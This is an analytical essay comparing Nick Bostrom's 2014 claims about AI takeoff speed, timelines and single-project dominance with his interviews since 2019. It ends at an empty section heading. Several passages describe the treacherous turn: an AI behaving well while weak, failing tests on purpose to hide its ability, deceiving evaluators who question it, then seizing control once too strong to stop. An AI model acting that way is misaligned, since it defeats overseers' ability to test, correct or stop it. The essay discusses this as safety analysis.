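# Nick Bostrom on language models, AI timelines and takeoff speed since 2019

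## What the 2014 book claimed about speed, dates and control

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term future and what might cut it short. In *Superintelligence*, published while he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, Bostrom (2014) asked how machines might come to surpass people in general intelligence, how quickly they could then advance far beyond the human level, and who would control the result. By superintelligence he meant any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. The book is dense, with more than forty pages of endnotes, but it became a Times best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

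When Bostrom wrote the book, the best AI systems were narrow. Chess programs could beat the best human players but do nothing else. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by extracting facts from text it did not understand as a person would. Large language models became central to the field only later. They learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and are then trained further to answer and act. Since 2019 Bostrom has commented on them in interviews, talks, papers and forum replies, and some of those comments are directly relevant to what he wrote in 2014.

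Comparing the two is hard because the book hedges so much. In the preface Bostrom warns that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and in an endnote he adds that he does not know which ones. He also says his argument does not require a breakthrough to be near. Most of the book concerns what happens after machines reach the human level, whenever that may be.

### Takeoff and its three speeds

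In the book, a takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom draws the capability of the most advanced AI system as a curve over time and marks some levels on it. The human baseline is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He fixes it at the 2014 level, so it doesn't change even if people become more capable. The takeoff starts when a machine reaches this baseline, which is about the point now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A higher level marks the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and the takeoff ends only when the system is vastly beyond that.

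AI progress below the human baseline is therefore not part of the takeoff, however fast it is. Someone could think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to take only a few hours.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last:

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing, beyond what they had prepared in advance |
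| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions to the problem, with little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |

The boundaries change in the next chapter, where the fast range extends to weeks and the slow range begins at "many years", so a takeoff of eight or nine years has no settled label. The word "moderate" can also mislead, because it would cover a machine that went from matching one person to outthinking all of humanity in eighteen months.

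A fast takeoff need not be discontinuous. A takeoff is fast if it takes little time, whereas progress is discontinuous if it jumps well above its earlier trend. Suppose a system's capability doubles every day for weeks before it reaches the human baseline, and keeps doubling every day afterwards. Ten days after reaching the baseline, the system is about a thousand times more capable, but it has never left its trend. A discontinuity could also be followed by a slow takeoff, for example if a program leapt overnight from far below human level to slightly above it and then needed forty years to get much further.

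Bostrom argues in the book that if programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else is in place, the final breakthrough could take an AI from below the human level to radically above it without passing through the levels in between. He also imagines an AI with two parts, one that applies specialised tricks and one that reasons generally. While the general reasoner is the weaker part, improving it doesn't change the AI's overall results. Once it overtakes the specialised part, overall performance starts to rise at the rate the reasoner had been improving all along, so an observer who saw only the results would report a sudden break.

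Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that some apparent jumps in machine intelligence may come from the scale people use to judge it. People see a wide gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, but the two are at nearly the same point on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine that climbed this scale steadily would look stupid for a long time, and might then cross the whole human range in a month or so.

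### The equation, and two cases worked through

To reason about speed, Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is intelligence. *O* is optimization power, the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It is the sum of contributions from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to being improved.

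Two cases show how much depends on *R*. In both, intelligence starts at 1, the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, and the initial growth rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) a year.

If recalcitrance stays constant, then $dI/dt = 0.693\,I$, and the solution is $I = e^{0.693t} \approx 2^t$. Intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, doubling every year and increasing a thousandfold in about ten years.

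Now let recalcitrance fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as capable is half as hard to improve. Dividing by $1/I$ brings in a second factor of *I*, and the equation becomes $dI/dt = 0.693\,I^2$. Its solution is

$$I = \frac{1}{1 - 0.693\,t}$$

The first doubling takes about 8.7 months, the next about 4.3, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to $1/0.693$, or about 1.44 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite value. With constant recalcitrance, the system would by then have reached only 2.7 times its starting level. Near the end of the curve, growing from 100 to 1,000 takes less than five days. The curve is still smooth throughout, so this is also an example of very fast growth without a jump.

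Bostrom works through a similar pair of cases, but his falling case also includes outside effort. People apply constant effort to improving the system, and its capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system's own contribution grows to equal theirs, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the curve diverges 18 months after the contributions become equal.

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, and Bostrom notes that the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The divergence therefore shows only that some assumption in the model must fail before 1.44 years are up, not the level of intelligence at which it fails. Recalcitrance might stop falling at three times the starting intelligence, which the system reaches in just under a year, or at a million times.

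Divergence is also a poor sign of speed. If recalcitrance fell very slowly, as intelligence to the power of minus 0.1, the formula would still diverge, but only after 14.4 years. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, growth would be linear and a thousandfold gain would take more than 1,400 years. All these curves start at the same rate of 0.693.

Takeoff speed therefore depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes above the human level, which nobody could measure in 2014. Intelligence has no agreed unit either, and Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody supplies one. In practice, one would infer recalcitrance from the effort spent and the improvement it produced. The equation helps organise the question of takeoff speed but can't provide a forecast by itself.

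### Why the book judged a slow takeoff less likely

Bostrom expects that a takeoff, if it comes, "will likely be explosive", though he concedes that history appears to count against this. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, so there is no precedent for a comparable change within days or months. He bases his expectation on both optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system's intelligence, and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it.

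Bostrom says recalcitrance might drop near the human level because unused resources would already be available. He calls such a reserve an overhang. The simplest is the hardware overhang. Once human-level software exists, its owners can buy more computers and run many copies, or faster ones. For a program that runs on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. The content overhang is everything people have already written down. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a web-crawling program. Within a few weeks it would master the Library of Congress and have more knowledge than any human being. Better algorithms may also be ready to use, though he thinks this less likely.

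Bostrom also expects the effort put into improving the system to rise during a takeoff. Early on, people still do most of the work, and a very promising machine attracts more researchers and money. Later the system may pass what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does together. AI systems then do the work that makes the next AI systems more capable, which is called recursive self-improvement, so each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next. The rapid rise in capability that this may drive is called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom argues that this feedback could produce a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises slightly.

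Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but he does not choose between fast and moderate. He says a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", because the first human-level machine might come from a large project that already uses expensive supercomputers, at a time when computer chips have stopped getting cheaper at their old rate. More hardware would then be hard to add.

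In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, one reader raised an obvious objection to the overhangs, asking why a machine that could read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. Similarly, if computing power is cheap and useful, developers will already have bought it. Another participant suggested that systems below the human level might be unable to use these resources at all, so that the ability arrives in one step, but recognized that this step would then need an explanation.

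The objection seems right as far as it goes, and Bostrom partly grants it in his own wording. He says that content recalcitrance will be low *if* an AI reaches human level without having had access to the material or without having been able to digest it. An AI that improves gradually by reading everything available, as language models have done, does not meet that condition. The feedback argument survives this objection, but the same thread contains a complaint about it too. Projects attract more effort all the time without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of their own improvements, and the book gives no estimate of how far effort would have to grow before the crossover. This is a fair criticism of the argument as written, though it does not show that the crossover won't happen.

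### From speed to a single leader

Takeoff speed matters to Bostrom mainly because it affects how many projects emerge with comparable power. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a tyranny, a dominant AI, a democratic world government, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

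The argument starts from how far rivals usually trail the leader. Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, among them the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country trailed the first by between one month (human spaceflight) and sixty (missiles with several separately aimed warheads). If the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes a takeoff lasting days before the rival begins, while many projects go through a takeoff lasting decades at the same time.

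A moderate takeoff could leave one project far ahead, or it could not. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month twelve, while its rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. Both projects were in takeoff at the same time, but the leader still gained an overwhelming advantage because growth was fastest after the crossover. That is why Bostrom can later write that a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage in a fast *or* moderate takeoff.

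A leading project could lose its lead if rivals copy its ideas, staff leave with its secrets, or a government seizes it or breaks it up. Bostrom answers that an AI system would have no disgruntled employees to poach, and that a project too far behind may be unable to use what the leader has found.

Bostrom also considers whether the leader would use its advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. Bostrom argues that human organisations hold back because they dislike large gambles, are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, have members who fear one another, and would suffer terrible harm in a war. A superintelligent machine might share few of these inhibitions, and enough technical superiority would reduce the harm it suffered in a war. He concludes that a singleton becomes more likely, but does not call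 it certain.

### Dates

Bostrom says much less in the book about when this might begin. He reports four small polls of AI researchers and conference participants, answered by 170 of the 549 people approached. Assuming no major disruption to science, they estimated when "human-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent probability, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

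Bostrom thought these figures put too little probability on late dates, since they gave only a 10 per cent chance that the machine would still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100. He gave no median year of his own. He drew only what he called a weak conclusion from the polls, that the machine had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much earlier or much later.

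In 2014, Bostrom was less sure than the surveyed experts that human-level machines would arrive this century, but he gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following relatively soon afterwards. The experts put the chance of it following within two years at 10 per cent, and within thirty years at 75 per cent.

### Motives, concealment and paths

If one system may end up in control, its goals matter a great deal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve a pointless goal as well as a noble one. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or to make paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, but Bostrom also thinks that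 without special effort the first superintelligence may well have a goal that people would find alien, because simple goals are easier to program than human flourishing. He notes, however, that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour in tests while it is weak is little evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. An AI with unfriendly goals has a reason to cooperate while people can still switch it off, and may even fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it acts on its real goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. It can also happen without early deceit. An AI built to please its sponsor might do so honestly for years, through useful answers and growing profits, until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's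 brain would please them more effectively.

Bostrom considers five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the emulation of a whole human brain in software, biological enhancement (chiefly through embryo selection), links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He expects AI to arrive first, perhaps by borrowing from brain research, but gives emulation some chance of being quicker. Biological enhancement would be slow and yield weaker results, and brain–computer links look unlikely to lead to superintelligence. Having several paths makes eventual success more likely, because if one is blocked, others remain open. The choice of path also affects safety. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, paths that rely on brute computing force are undesirable because they could succeed while the developers only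 partly understand what they are building.

### The claims and the four verdicts

Put briefly, the claims of 2014 are these:

1. A takeoff will more likely be fast or moderate than slow, though a slow one remains possible.
2. Feedback drives the speed: effort rises as machines take over their own improvement, and recalcitrance may fall near the human level.
3. Progress could be discontinuous, for instance if a single missing insight held everything up.
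4. Human-level machine intelligence has a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but late dates deserve more probability than the polled experts gave them.
5. A fast or moderate takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which could lead to a singleton.
6. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, and without special effort a machine's motives may be alien.
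7. A system may behave well only for as long as it is weak.
8. Several technical paths could lead to superintelligence, with AI the likeliest to get there first.

Verdicts are based only on what Bostrom himself said or wrote in 2019 or later, not on interviewers' summaries or events he has not commented on. Where his statements conflict, the verdict follows the latest one. A claim with two parts, such as the sixth, can receive a separate verdict for each part.

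- *Kept*: he restates the claim with about the same scope and at least the same confidence.
- *Softened*: he restates it with more doubt, or for a narrower range of cases.
- *Set aside*: he drops it in his own words, or says something that contradicts it.
- *Not addressed*: no later statement of his on the claim has turned up. Silence does not count as agreement.

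## 2019 to 2023: interviews before and just after ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few fluent paragraphs before losing coherence. The AI systems that impressed people most at the time still played games. By the end of 2023, ChatGPT had been public for a year and governments were meeting to discuss the dangers of AI. Bostrom gave interviews before and after this change. Before ChatGPT he talked about the speed of a takeoff but gave no dates, while in 2023 he talked about dates and language models but not about how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take.

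The earliest recording, Bostrom's episode of *Sommar i P1*, a Swedish radio series in which guests talk alone, is hard to date. He mentions the Swedish edition of his book, which came out in 2017, so he recorded the episode that year or later. He spoke most fully about takeoff in *Nick Bostrom*, a 2020 interview with the AI researcher Lex Fridman on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The 2023 sources are The New York Times' *What if A.I. Sentience Is a Question of Degree?*, from April, and a conversation with Florence Read of the website UnHerd. Bostrom told Read that Britain had recently held its AI summit and that the White House had just issued executive orders, so they must have spoken late in the year.

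He also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2019. Fridman returned to that conversation in his own interview with Bostrom. The outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast website lists that discussion with the topics on the simulation argument, Bostrom's reasoning about whether people are living in a computer simulation, so it probably adds nothing on AI.

| Interview | Dates | Takeoff speed | Language models |
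|---|---|---|---|
| *Sommar i P1*, 2017 or later | No date for superintelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020 | Nothing | An intelligence explosion is fairly likely; it could be overnight or take a few years | Nothing in the part on superintelligence |
| The New York Times, April 2023 | Timelines have become shorter | Nothing | They do more than repeat text |
| Read, late 2023 | No clear barrier to AGI within a year or two | Nothing direct | Scaling them up unlocked new abilities; they could serve surveillance and persuasion |

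### Before ChatGPT: an explosion without a date

Bostrom spoke without an interviewer on *Sommar i P1* and spent most of the programme on his own life. He explained what superintelligence is and why it may be hard to make it do what people want. He said that technology would at some point fundamentally change the human condition, but that the timing was uncertain. The closest he came to a forecast was saying that programs with abilities like those of a mouse or a cat might arrive in the near future, which he mentioned to raise a question about their moral status.

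After an hour and forty minutes on the simulation argument, Fridman asked for Bostrom's intuition about an intelligence explosion, as opposed to a slow and gradual process. Bostrom replied that we do not know how explosive it will be, but it seemed "fairly likely" to him that AI progress would at some point become extremely rapid, roughly when machines were about level with people in core mental abilities. He wondered how fast this would have to be to count as an explosion, whether literally overnight or over a few years. He guessed that he thought an explosion more probable than the average AI researcher did.

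In the 2014 book's terms, "overnight" is a fast takeoff and "a few years" is a moderate one. Bostrom did not choose between them in 2014 or 2020, and his view differed from the experts' in the same direction both times. This suggests he still thought a takeoff was more likely to be fast or moderate than slow. But the evidence is thin, since it is one spoken answer in which he gave no reasons and mentioned neither falling recalcitrance nor machines taking over their own improvement. He was firmer that AI is very unlikely to hit a ceiling at or near the human level.

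Bostrom qualified his answer by saying that the concept of human equivalence starts to break down when you look at it closely. Later in the interview he gave the example of Google's search engine, which is far better than any person at retrieving text but cannot do most other things. This makes takeoff speed harder to define than it was in the book, because a takeoff starts at the human level and has no clear starting point if machines reach that level in different abilities at different times. Suppose an AI matches people at mathematics in one year, learns to run a large project as well as they can four years later, and becomes superintelligent a week after that. The takeoff would be moderate if measured from the mathematics (about four years) and fast if measured from the project management (a week).

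He and Fridman also compared two game-playing programs. Fridman felt that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself, was much more intelligent than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Bostrom agreed that AlphaZero had much more of one important part of general intelligence, the ability to become good at an unfamiliar domain. He expected people to feel more strongly that machines were getting smart as this ability became more general. He drew no conclusion about dates. He insisted that how far away superintelligence is was "a very different question" from how much it could eventually do, and he thought that people who mixed the two tended to overrate AI in the near term and underrate it in the long term.

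### The speed assumed in print

The policy paper *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also published in 2020, discusses takeoff speed in more detail. It is about how governments should act if superintelligence is coming this century. Bostrom wrote it with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who worked with him on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote the first version in 2016 and the published version in 2018, before GPT-2.

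The paper is meant to be useful to readers who disagree about politics. Bostrom and his two co-authors take whatever weight *X* a reader already gives to an aim, such as economic equality, and ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence, *Y*, should change that weight. The new weight is $f_Y(X)$. Two governments might value quick decisions to very different degrees today, and the paper advises both to value them more if superintelligence is on its way. The subtitle calls this a "vector field" approach because it recommends a direction of change.

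How far to move depends on how fast events will go, and Bostrom and colleagues make several assumptions about that speed. Early superintelligent machines may quickly build better ones, "plausibly leading to an 'intelligence explosion'". Economic growth rates could rise by several orders of magnitude. In many scenarios, events of historic importance would happen faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty. Bostrom and colleagues say they will not argue for these assumptions. Readers who reject them can treat the paper as an exercise.

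The growth assumption is the easiest to quantify. They calculate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger for 5 per cent of it to pay everyone alive $40,000 a year and more besides, which takes about six doublings. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects doublings every year or even every month after human-level machines arrive, which would shorten the time to six years or six months. But Hanson's estimate is for an economy run by software copies of human brains. Bostrom told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, when Hanson's 2016 book on the subject was new, that he thought this route to machine intelligence less likely than Hanson did.

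The paper's advice best fits a moderate takeoff, though the term does not appear in it. It recommends that governments either become able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements at short notice, or slow AI development until decisions can catch up. Neither would help much in a takeoff lasting hours. Even a very quick constitutional change takes weeks, so the advice depends on governments either having some months to act or having acted beforehand.

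The paper is more cautious than the 2014 book about whether there would be a single winner. The book says that a fast or moderate takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The paper says only that the first superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, would gain such an advantage "in some scenarios", and it expressly makes no claim that wealth and power are likely to become concentrated. It adds that if states were about to destroy one another or everyone else, an actor with an overwhelming lead might be able to stabilise the world. The more cautious wording does not show that Bostrom had retreated from his earlier view, because the paper lists possibilities for policymakers to prepare for and did not need to say how probable each one was. The text also reached its final form before 2019, so it is weak evidence of what he believed later.

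A footnote in the paper reports surveys in which most AI researchers thought human-level machines were more likely than not to exist by 2050 or by 2060. Bostrom and his co-authors gave no estimate of their own.

### 2023: shorter timelines and no known barrier

Bostrom began to comment on AI timelines after language models had made them a public question. In April 2023, in an interview mainly about sentience, The New York Times asked him whether chatbots just regurgitate what people have fed into them. He said that this description does language models an injustice, and that they show glimpses of creativity, insight and understanding, and perhaps the rudiments of reasoning. He thought variants of them might soon develop a conception of themselves as persisting through time and form relationships with people.

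The interviewer then asked how credible the existential threat from AI was, since more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers had just signed a public letter of warning. Bostrom said his view of the risk had not changed, but that "the timelines now are shorter than they used to be". He thought people should have spent the past three decades preparing for superintelligence, and compared what they had done instead to sitting on the couch eating popcorn.

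Bostrom named no year in his remark about timelines, and "the timelines" could mean his own or the whole field's. The remark is also consistent with his view in 2014 that late dates deserved more probability than the surveyed experts gave them. Those experts' median was 2040, so someone who moved their own median from 2070 to 2050 would have shortened it by twenty years and still have a later estimate than the experts.

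Half a year later, Read asked Bostrom how close the world was to a singularity, or to an AGI beyond human control. Bostrom went further this time, saying there was "no obvious clear barrier" that would necessarily stop systems from reaching this level in the next year or the year after. He added that this did not make such an early arrival the most likely scenario.

His refusal to rule this out reveals very little about what he expected, since it is consistent with giving AGI either a 2 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2025. No machine took control from people in those two years, but that hardly counts against a possibility he had only declined to rule out. The book had already allowed some chance of human-level machines arriving much earlier than mid-century. By 2023, Bostrom was willing to say in public that they might arrive the next year. He still claimed that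 an arrival by mid-century had a sizeable chance. He had not withdrawn the claim that late dates deserve extra weight, but he no longer argued for it.

Bostrom left the early dates open because nobody could tell what would happen when OpenAI scaled up GPT-4 to make GPT-5. Scaling up GPT-3 to make GPT-4 had unlocked new abilities. He also mentioned "grokking", in which a neural network that has been learning a task slowly and badly suddenly becomes good at it. He described this as the moment when the system "kind of gets it". For example, there are 144 possible sums on a twelve-hour clock, where nine plus five makes two. A network that has seen 100 of them might memorise those and still only guess at the other 44, getting about four right. If it then learns the rule, its score on those 44 rises almost at once to full marks.

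This resembles one of the book's arguments for discontinuous progress, in which a single missing insight delays everything else. But it is a smaller claim, because a sudden jump in one skill does not make overall progress sudden. If an AI acquires a thousand skills, each overnight but at an even rate over five years, it gains about 200 skills a year and its overall ability climbs steadily. Overall ability jumps only if the skill that suddenly improves is one that many others depend on, such as reasoning or AI research itself. Bostrom was explaining why AGI might come soon. He did not say whether he expected such a jump or how long superintelligence would take after AGI.

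### Language models in the hands of a government

Read also asked whether AI threatened freedom. Bostrom began with a limit on what governments can do with the information they have. For a couple of decades they have been able to collect huge quantities of phone calls and social-media posts, but they need people to go through them. An agency can map who talks to whom and assign an analyst to read one suspicious person's emails, but it can't have analysts read everyone's. If 50 million adults each sent 40 messages a day and an analyst needed ten seconds per message, reading them all would take almost 700,000 analysts working eight hours a day.

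AI removes this limit, Bostrom said, because it can analyse everybody's political opinions at the same time. With access to people's communications, a government could form a good idea of what each citizen thinks of it, then write each of them a different persuasive message instead of using one campaign slogan for all. If it added facial recognition, gait recognition and credit card records, it might use one large model to work out what people were doing and planning. A sufficiently powerful regime might thus make itself immune to overthrow. He expected other pressures to arrive at the same time, including automated persuasion bots and social companions, built from language models, that people could find compelling and addictive.

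Both halves of this worry are in the policy paper, which he and his co-authors had finished five years earlier. They imagined a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and concluded that a person's consent would then no longer be enough to make a deal acceptable. A ruler who knows who the dissidents are still depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. Bostrom and his colleagues added a point missing from the interview, that automated security systems would let a regime do without the support of wider elites. This makes the argument for permanent tyranny much stronger. By 2023, language models could plausibly do the reading, so the worry no longer rested on a hypothetical machine.

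This is consistent with what Bostrom claimed in 2014. In the book, a single power might take control of the world by getting through a takeoff first. The interview adds a second route, in which a regime entrenches itself without a takeoff, using tools well short of superintelligence. On its own, this route leads only to an unshakeable government in one country, which falls short of the book's singleton. Bostrom told Read that a global surveillance dystopia nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe, but he did not say how a national regime would become a global one.

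### Alarm that goes too far

Bostrom's other new concern in the UnHerd interview was that people might become too afraid of AI, which he had started to worry about slightly over the past year or so. He said public opinion moves in herds, and AI could become so stigmatized that nobody dared say anything good about it. The result might be a "permafrost", a more or less permanent ban on developing advanced AI. He still thought this unlikely, but more likely than he had a year before.

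He had said similar but milder things before. He told Fitch that the book had achieved its aim of drawing attention to the risk and that "Panic is not what we need". At the time, he feared that AI developers would feel accused of villainy, band together and deny that there was any danger. In 2020 he told Fridman that the discussion had neglected the risks of AI for years but had come to neglect the benefits.

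Bostrom's remarks suggest that his worry about AI itself did not lessen. He told Fitch that the field no longer needed a higher level of concern. In 2023, when the public was paying far more attention, he told Read that the right level was still slightly above the existing one and that AI was "more dangerous than most people have realised". He wanted concern to stop rising once it reached the right level, but doubted that it would.

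Part of Bostrom's case is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology and finally superintelligence, humanity has to survive three separate risks. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two. For example, if biology and nanotechnology each have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and AI has a 20 per cent chance, the total risk is about 35 per cent with AI last (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) and 20 per cent with AI first.

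Bostrom conceded that the matter is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. On the same numbers, if hurrying raised the risk from AI above 35 per cent, having it first would no longer be an advantage. The argument about order is also not enough to condemn a permanent ban, because without AI only the risks from biology and nanotechnology remain, and together they come to 19 per cent, slightly less than the 20 per cent with AI first. Bostrom gave two other reasons against a ban. Civilisation is unlikely to stay on track for the thousand years that people might want to wait, so other risks would keep adding up. He also believes that all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence, so giving it up would mean giving up those futures too. The force of this second reason depends on how much the reader values such futures.

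A lasting ban is also hard to reconcile with the book's claim that several technical paths could lead to superintelligence, because it would have to block all of them, in every country, more or less for ever. Bostrom did not explain to Read how a stigma could achieve that. A world government with the surveillance powers he had just described could perhaps enforce such a ban, but he did not say so.

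Bostrom's worry about public alarm shifts the emphasis of his 2014 book but doesn't change its claims, which are about what machines will do and how fast, not about how frightened the public should be. In the same interview, he described the technical danger much as he had in the book. In his account, a method for steering an AI has to keep working after the system has become smarter than its builders and they can no longer understand what it is doing, and they may have to get this right on the first try.

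### A recording that came out late

The media company Big Think released an interview with Bostrom in November 2025, but probably recorded it before April 2024. The interview presents him as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed that month. His biography for Hidden Forces' *Meaning and Purpose in a Solved World* calls him the institute's founding director and adds a newer post, principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Somebody may have attached an old biography to a new recording, but it is more likely that Big Think held back or re-released an older one, since anyone writing an introduction in late 2025 would have had access to the newer post. This evidence doesn't establish an exact recording date.

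Bostrom told Read in 2023 that AGI might arrive the following year or the year after, meaning 2024 or 2025. Dating the remark to November 2025 would wrongly change those years to 2026 or 2027. Because his timelines were getting shorter, his comments about dates in the Big Think piece are not evidence of what he thought in 2025.

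## 2024: why human-like language models surprised him

Bostrom said very little about takeoff speed in 2023, but he returned to it in spring 2024 while promoting *Deep Utopia*. The book is about what would give human life a point in a "solved world", where superintelligence has arrived and gone well (Bostrom, 2024). Some interviewers also asked what he now thought of *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom explained most fully on two podcasts why human-like language models surprised him. One was The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI*, probably recorded on 5 April 2024, since an earthquake alert in New York interrupted the conversation. The other was Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, an August 2024 interview with the host Spencer Greenberg. He told both hosts that language models had turned out to be strikingly human-like.

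### Giving a machine a pep talk

Greenberg asked whether ChatGPT and other breakthroughs had changed Bostrom's views since *Superintelligence*. Bostrom said that in broad outline the book had "held up really well" and he had not changed his mind, though people could now see more of the details. He found it "a bit surprising" that current AI systems are "very anthropomorphic", with human-like quirks. He said you sometimes almost have to give a language model a pep talk to get the best out of it. It does better if you tell it to think step by step, or that your job depends on the answer. This would have seemed ridiculous ten or twenty years earlier.

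He had given Bullas the same example in the spring, and contrasted it with "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Such a program for planning delivery routes has no rule about encouragement, so if a user typed that their job was at stake, it would ignore the words or stop with an error.

One explanation for the difference is that language models learn from text that people wrote. To predict that text well, a model has to pick up what people mean by words such as "promise" and "careful", and how people usually behave. People tend to reply with more care when they read that a job is at stake than when they read an idle question. When a user writes that their job is at stake, the model continues the way human writing usually does, whether or not it has any feelings about the job.

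Bostrom gave Bullas a different explanation. He said the resemblance could be a coincidence, but he thought there were probably "deeper shared structures" between the human brain and large transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. He said both generalise, develop intuitions and find patterns in data, though the models still lack some elements of human thought.

If the resemblance comes from human text, it should fade when systems learn mainly from their own trial and error instead. Some of it should remain if it comes from shared structure.

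The pep talk is also weaker evidence of a human-like mind than it looks. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, using what it has already written to produce the next piece. If it answers 17 × 24 without showing any steps, it has to produce 408 immediately. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add two numbers. Thinking step by step would help any system that has limited working memory and somewhere to write. The plea about the user's job is better evidence because it contributes nothing to the calculation.

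### What ordinary language offers to alignment

Near the end of his conversation with Bullas, Bostrom said that people instruct the leading AI systems by writing English instead of computer code. (The published transcript swaps the two speakers' names here, so his words appear under Bullas's name.) He said this makes some alignment issues look different, and that being able to state goals in ordinary language might offer "new affordances". He did not say what they were, but the 2014 book suggests one.

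In the book, Bostrom expected alien motives partly because simple goals are easier to program than human flourishing. A programmer can write code that counts paperclips, but nobody knows how to write code that measures whether a life is going well. Developers of a language model don't need such code. Even while the model is well short of superintelligence, they can refer to flourishing by name, because it has learned from a vast number of passages in which people describe good and bad lives and argue about the difference. They can also test how well it understands the idea. For example, they might ask whether a patient who spends forty years sedated and content is flourishing, then change the details and ask again.

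This removes much of the book's difficulty about describing the goal, but a model can understand a goal without having it, just as a con artist can understand his victim's hopes without sharing them. A model that predicts human writing has to be able to imitate cruel people as well as kind ones, and its later training affects which it ends up resembling. Human motives would not guarantee safety either, because dictators have human motives too.

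The book made an exception for a mind copied from a human brain, which might inherit human motives. A language model is an intermediate case because it learns from what people write, not directly from how their brains work. Writing can describe a person's jealousy without containing whatever caused it.

The human-like character of language models therefore weakens one of the book's reasons for expecting alien motives, but it does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom still worried about alien motives, and told Greenberg that a future run by a "paperclip maximizer" would fail to realise much of its potential value.

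Questioning a system in English helps even less with the treacherous turn, the danger that an AI behaves well only while it is weak. Suppose developers ask a model 10,000 times what it would do if nobody could switch it off, and every answer is reassuring. The model could be honest, or it could be dishonest and have recognised the test. Human writing also contains many examples of deceit for a model trained on it to learn from.

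Bad answers are more informative than good ones. If researchers catch a weak model deceiving them, they learn that their training methods can produce deception, and they still have time to change those methods. A long period with human-like but limited systems is therefore valuable, even if good behaviour during it proves little.

In these interviews, Bostrom expressed surprise at the resemblance between language models and humans, but he did not comment on how long it had lasted or claim that it makes AI safe. He described alignment to Greenberg as a technical problem that people good at maths and computer science still have to solve by being clever. He did not discuss the treacherous turn with either host.

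### Useful systems before the takeoff

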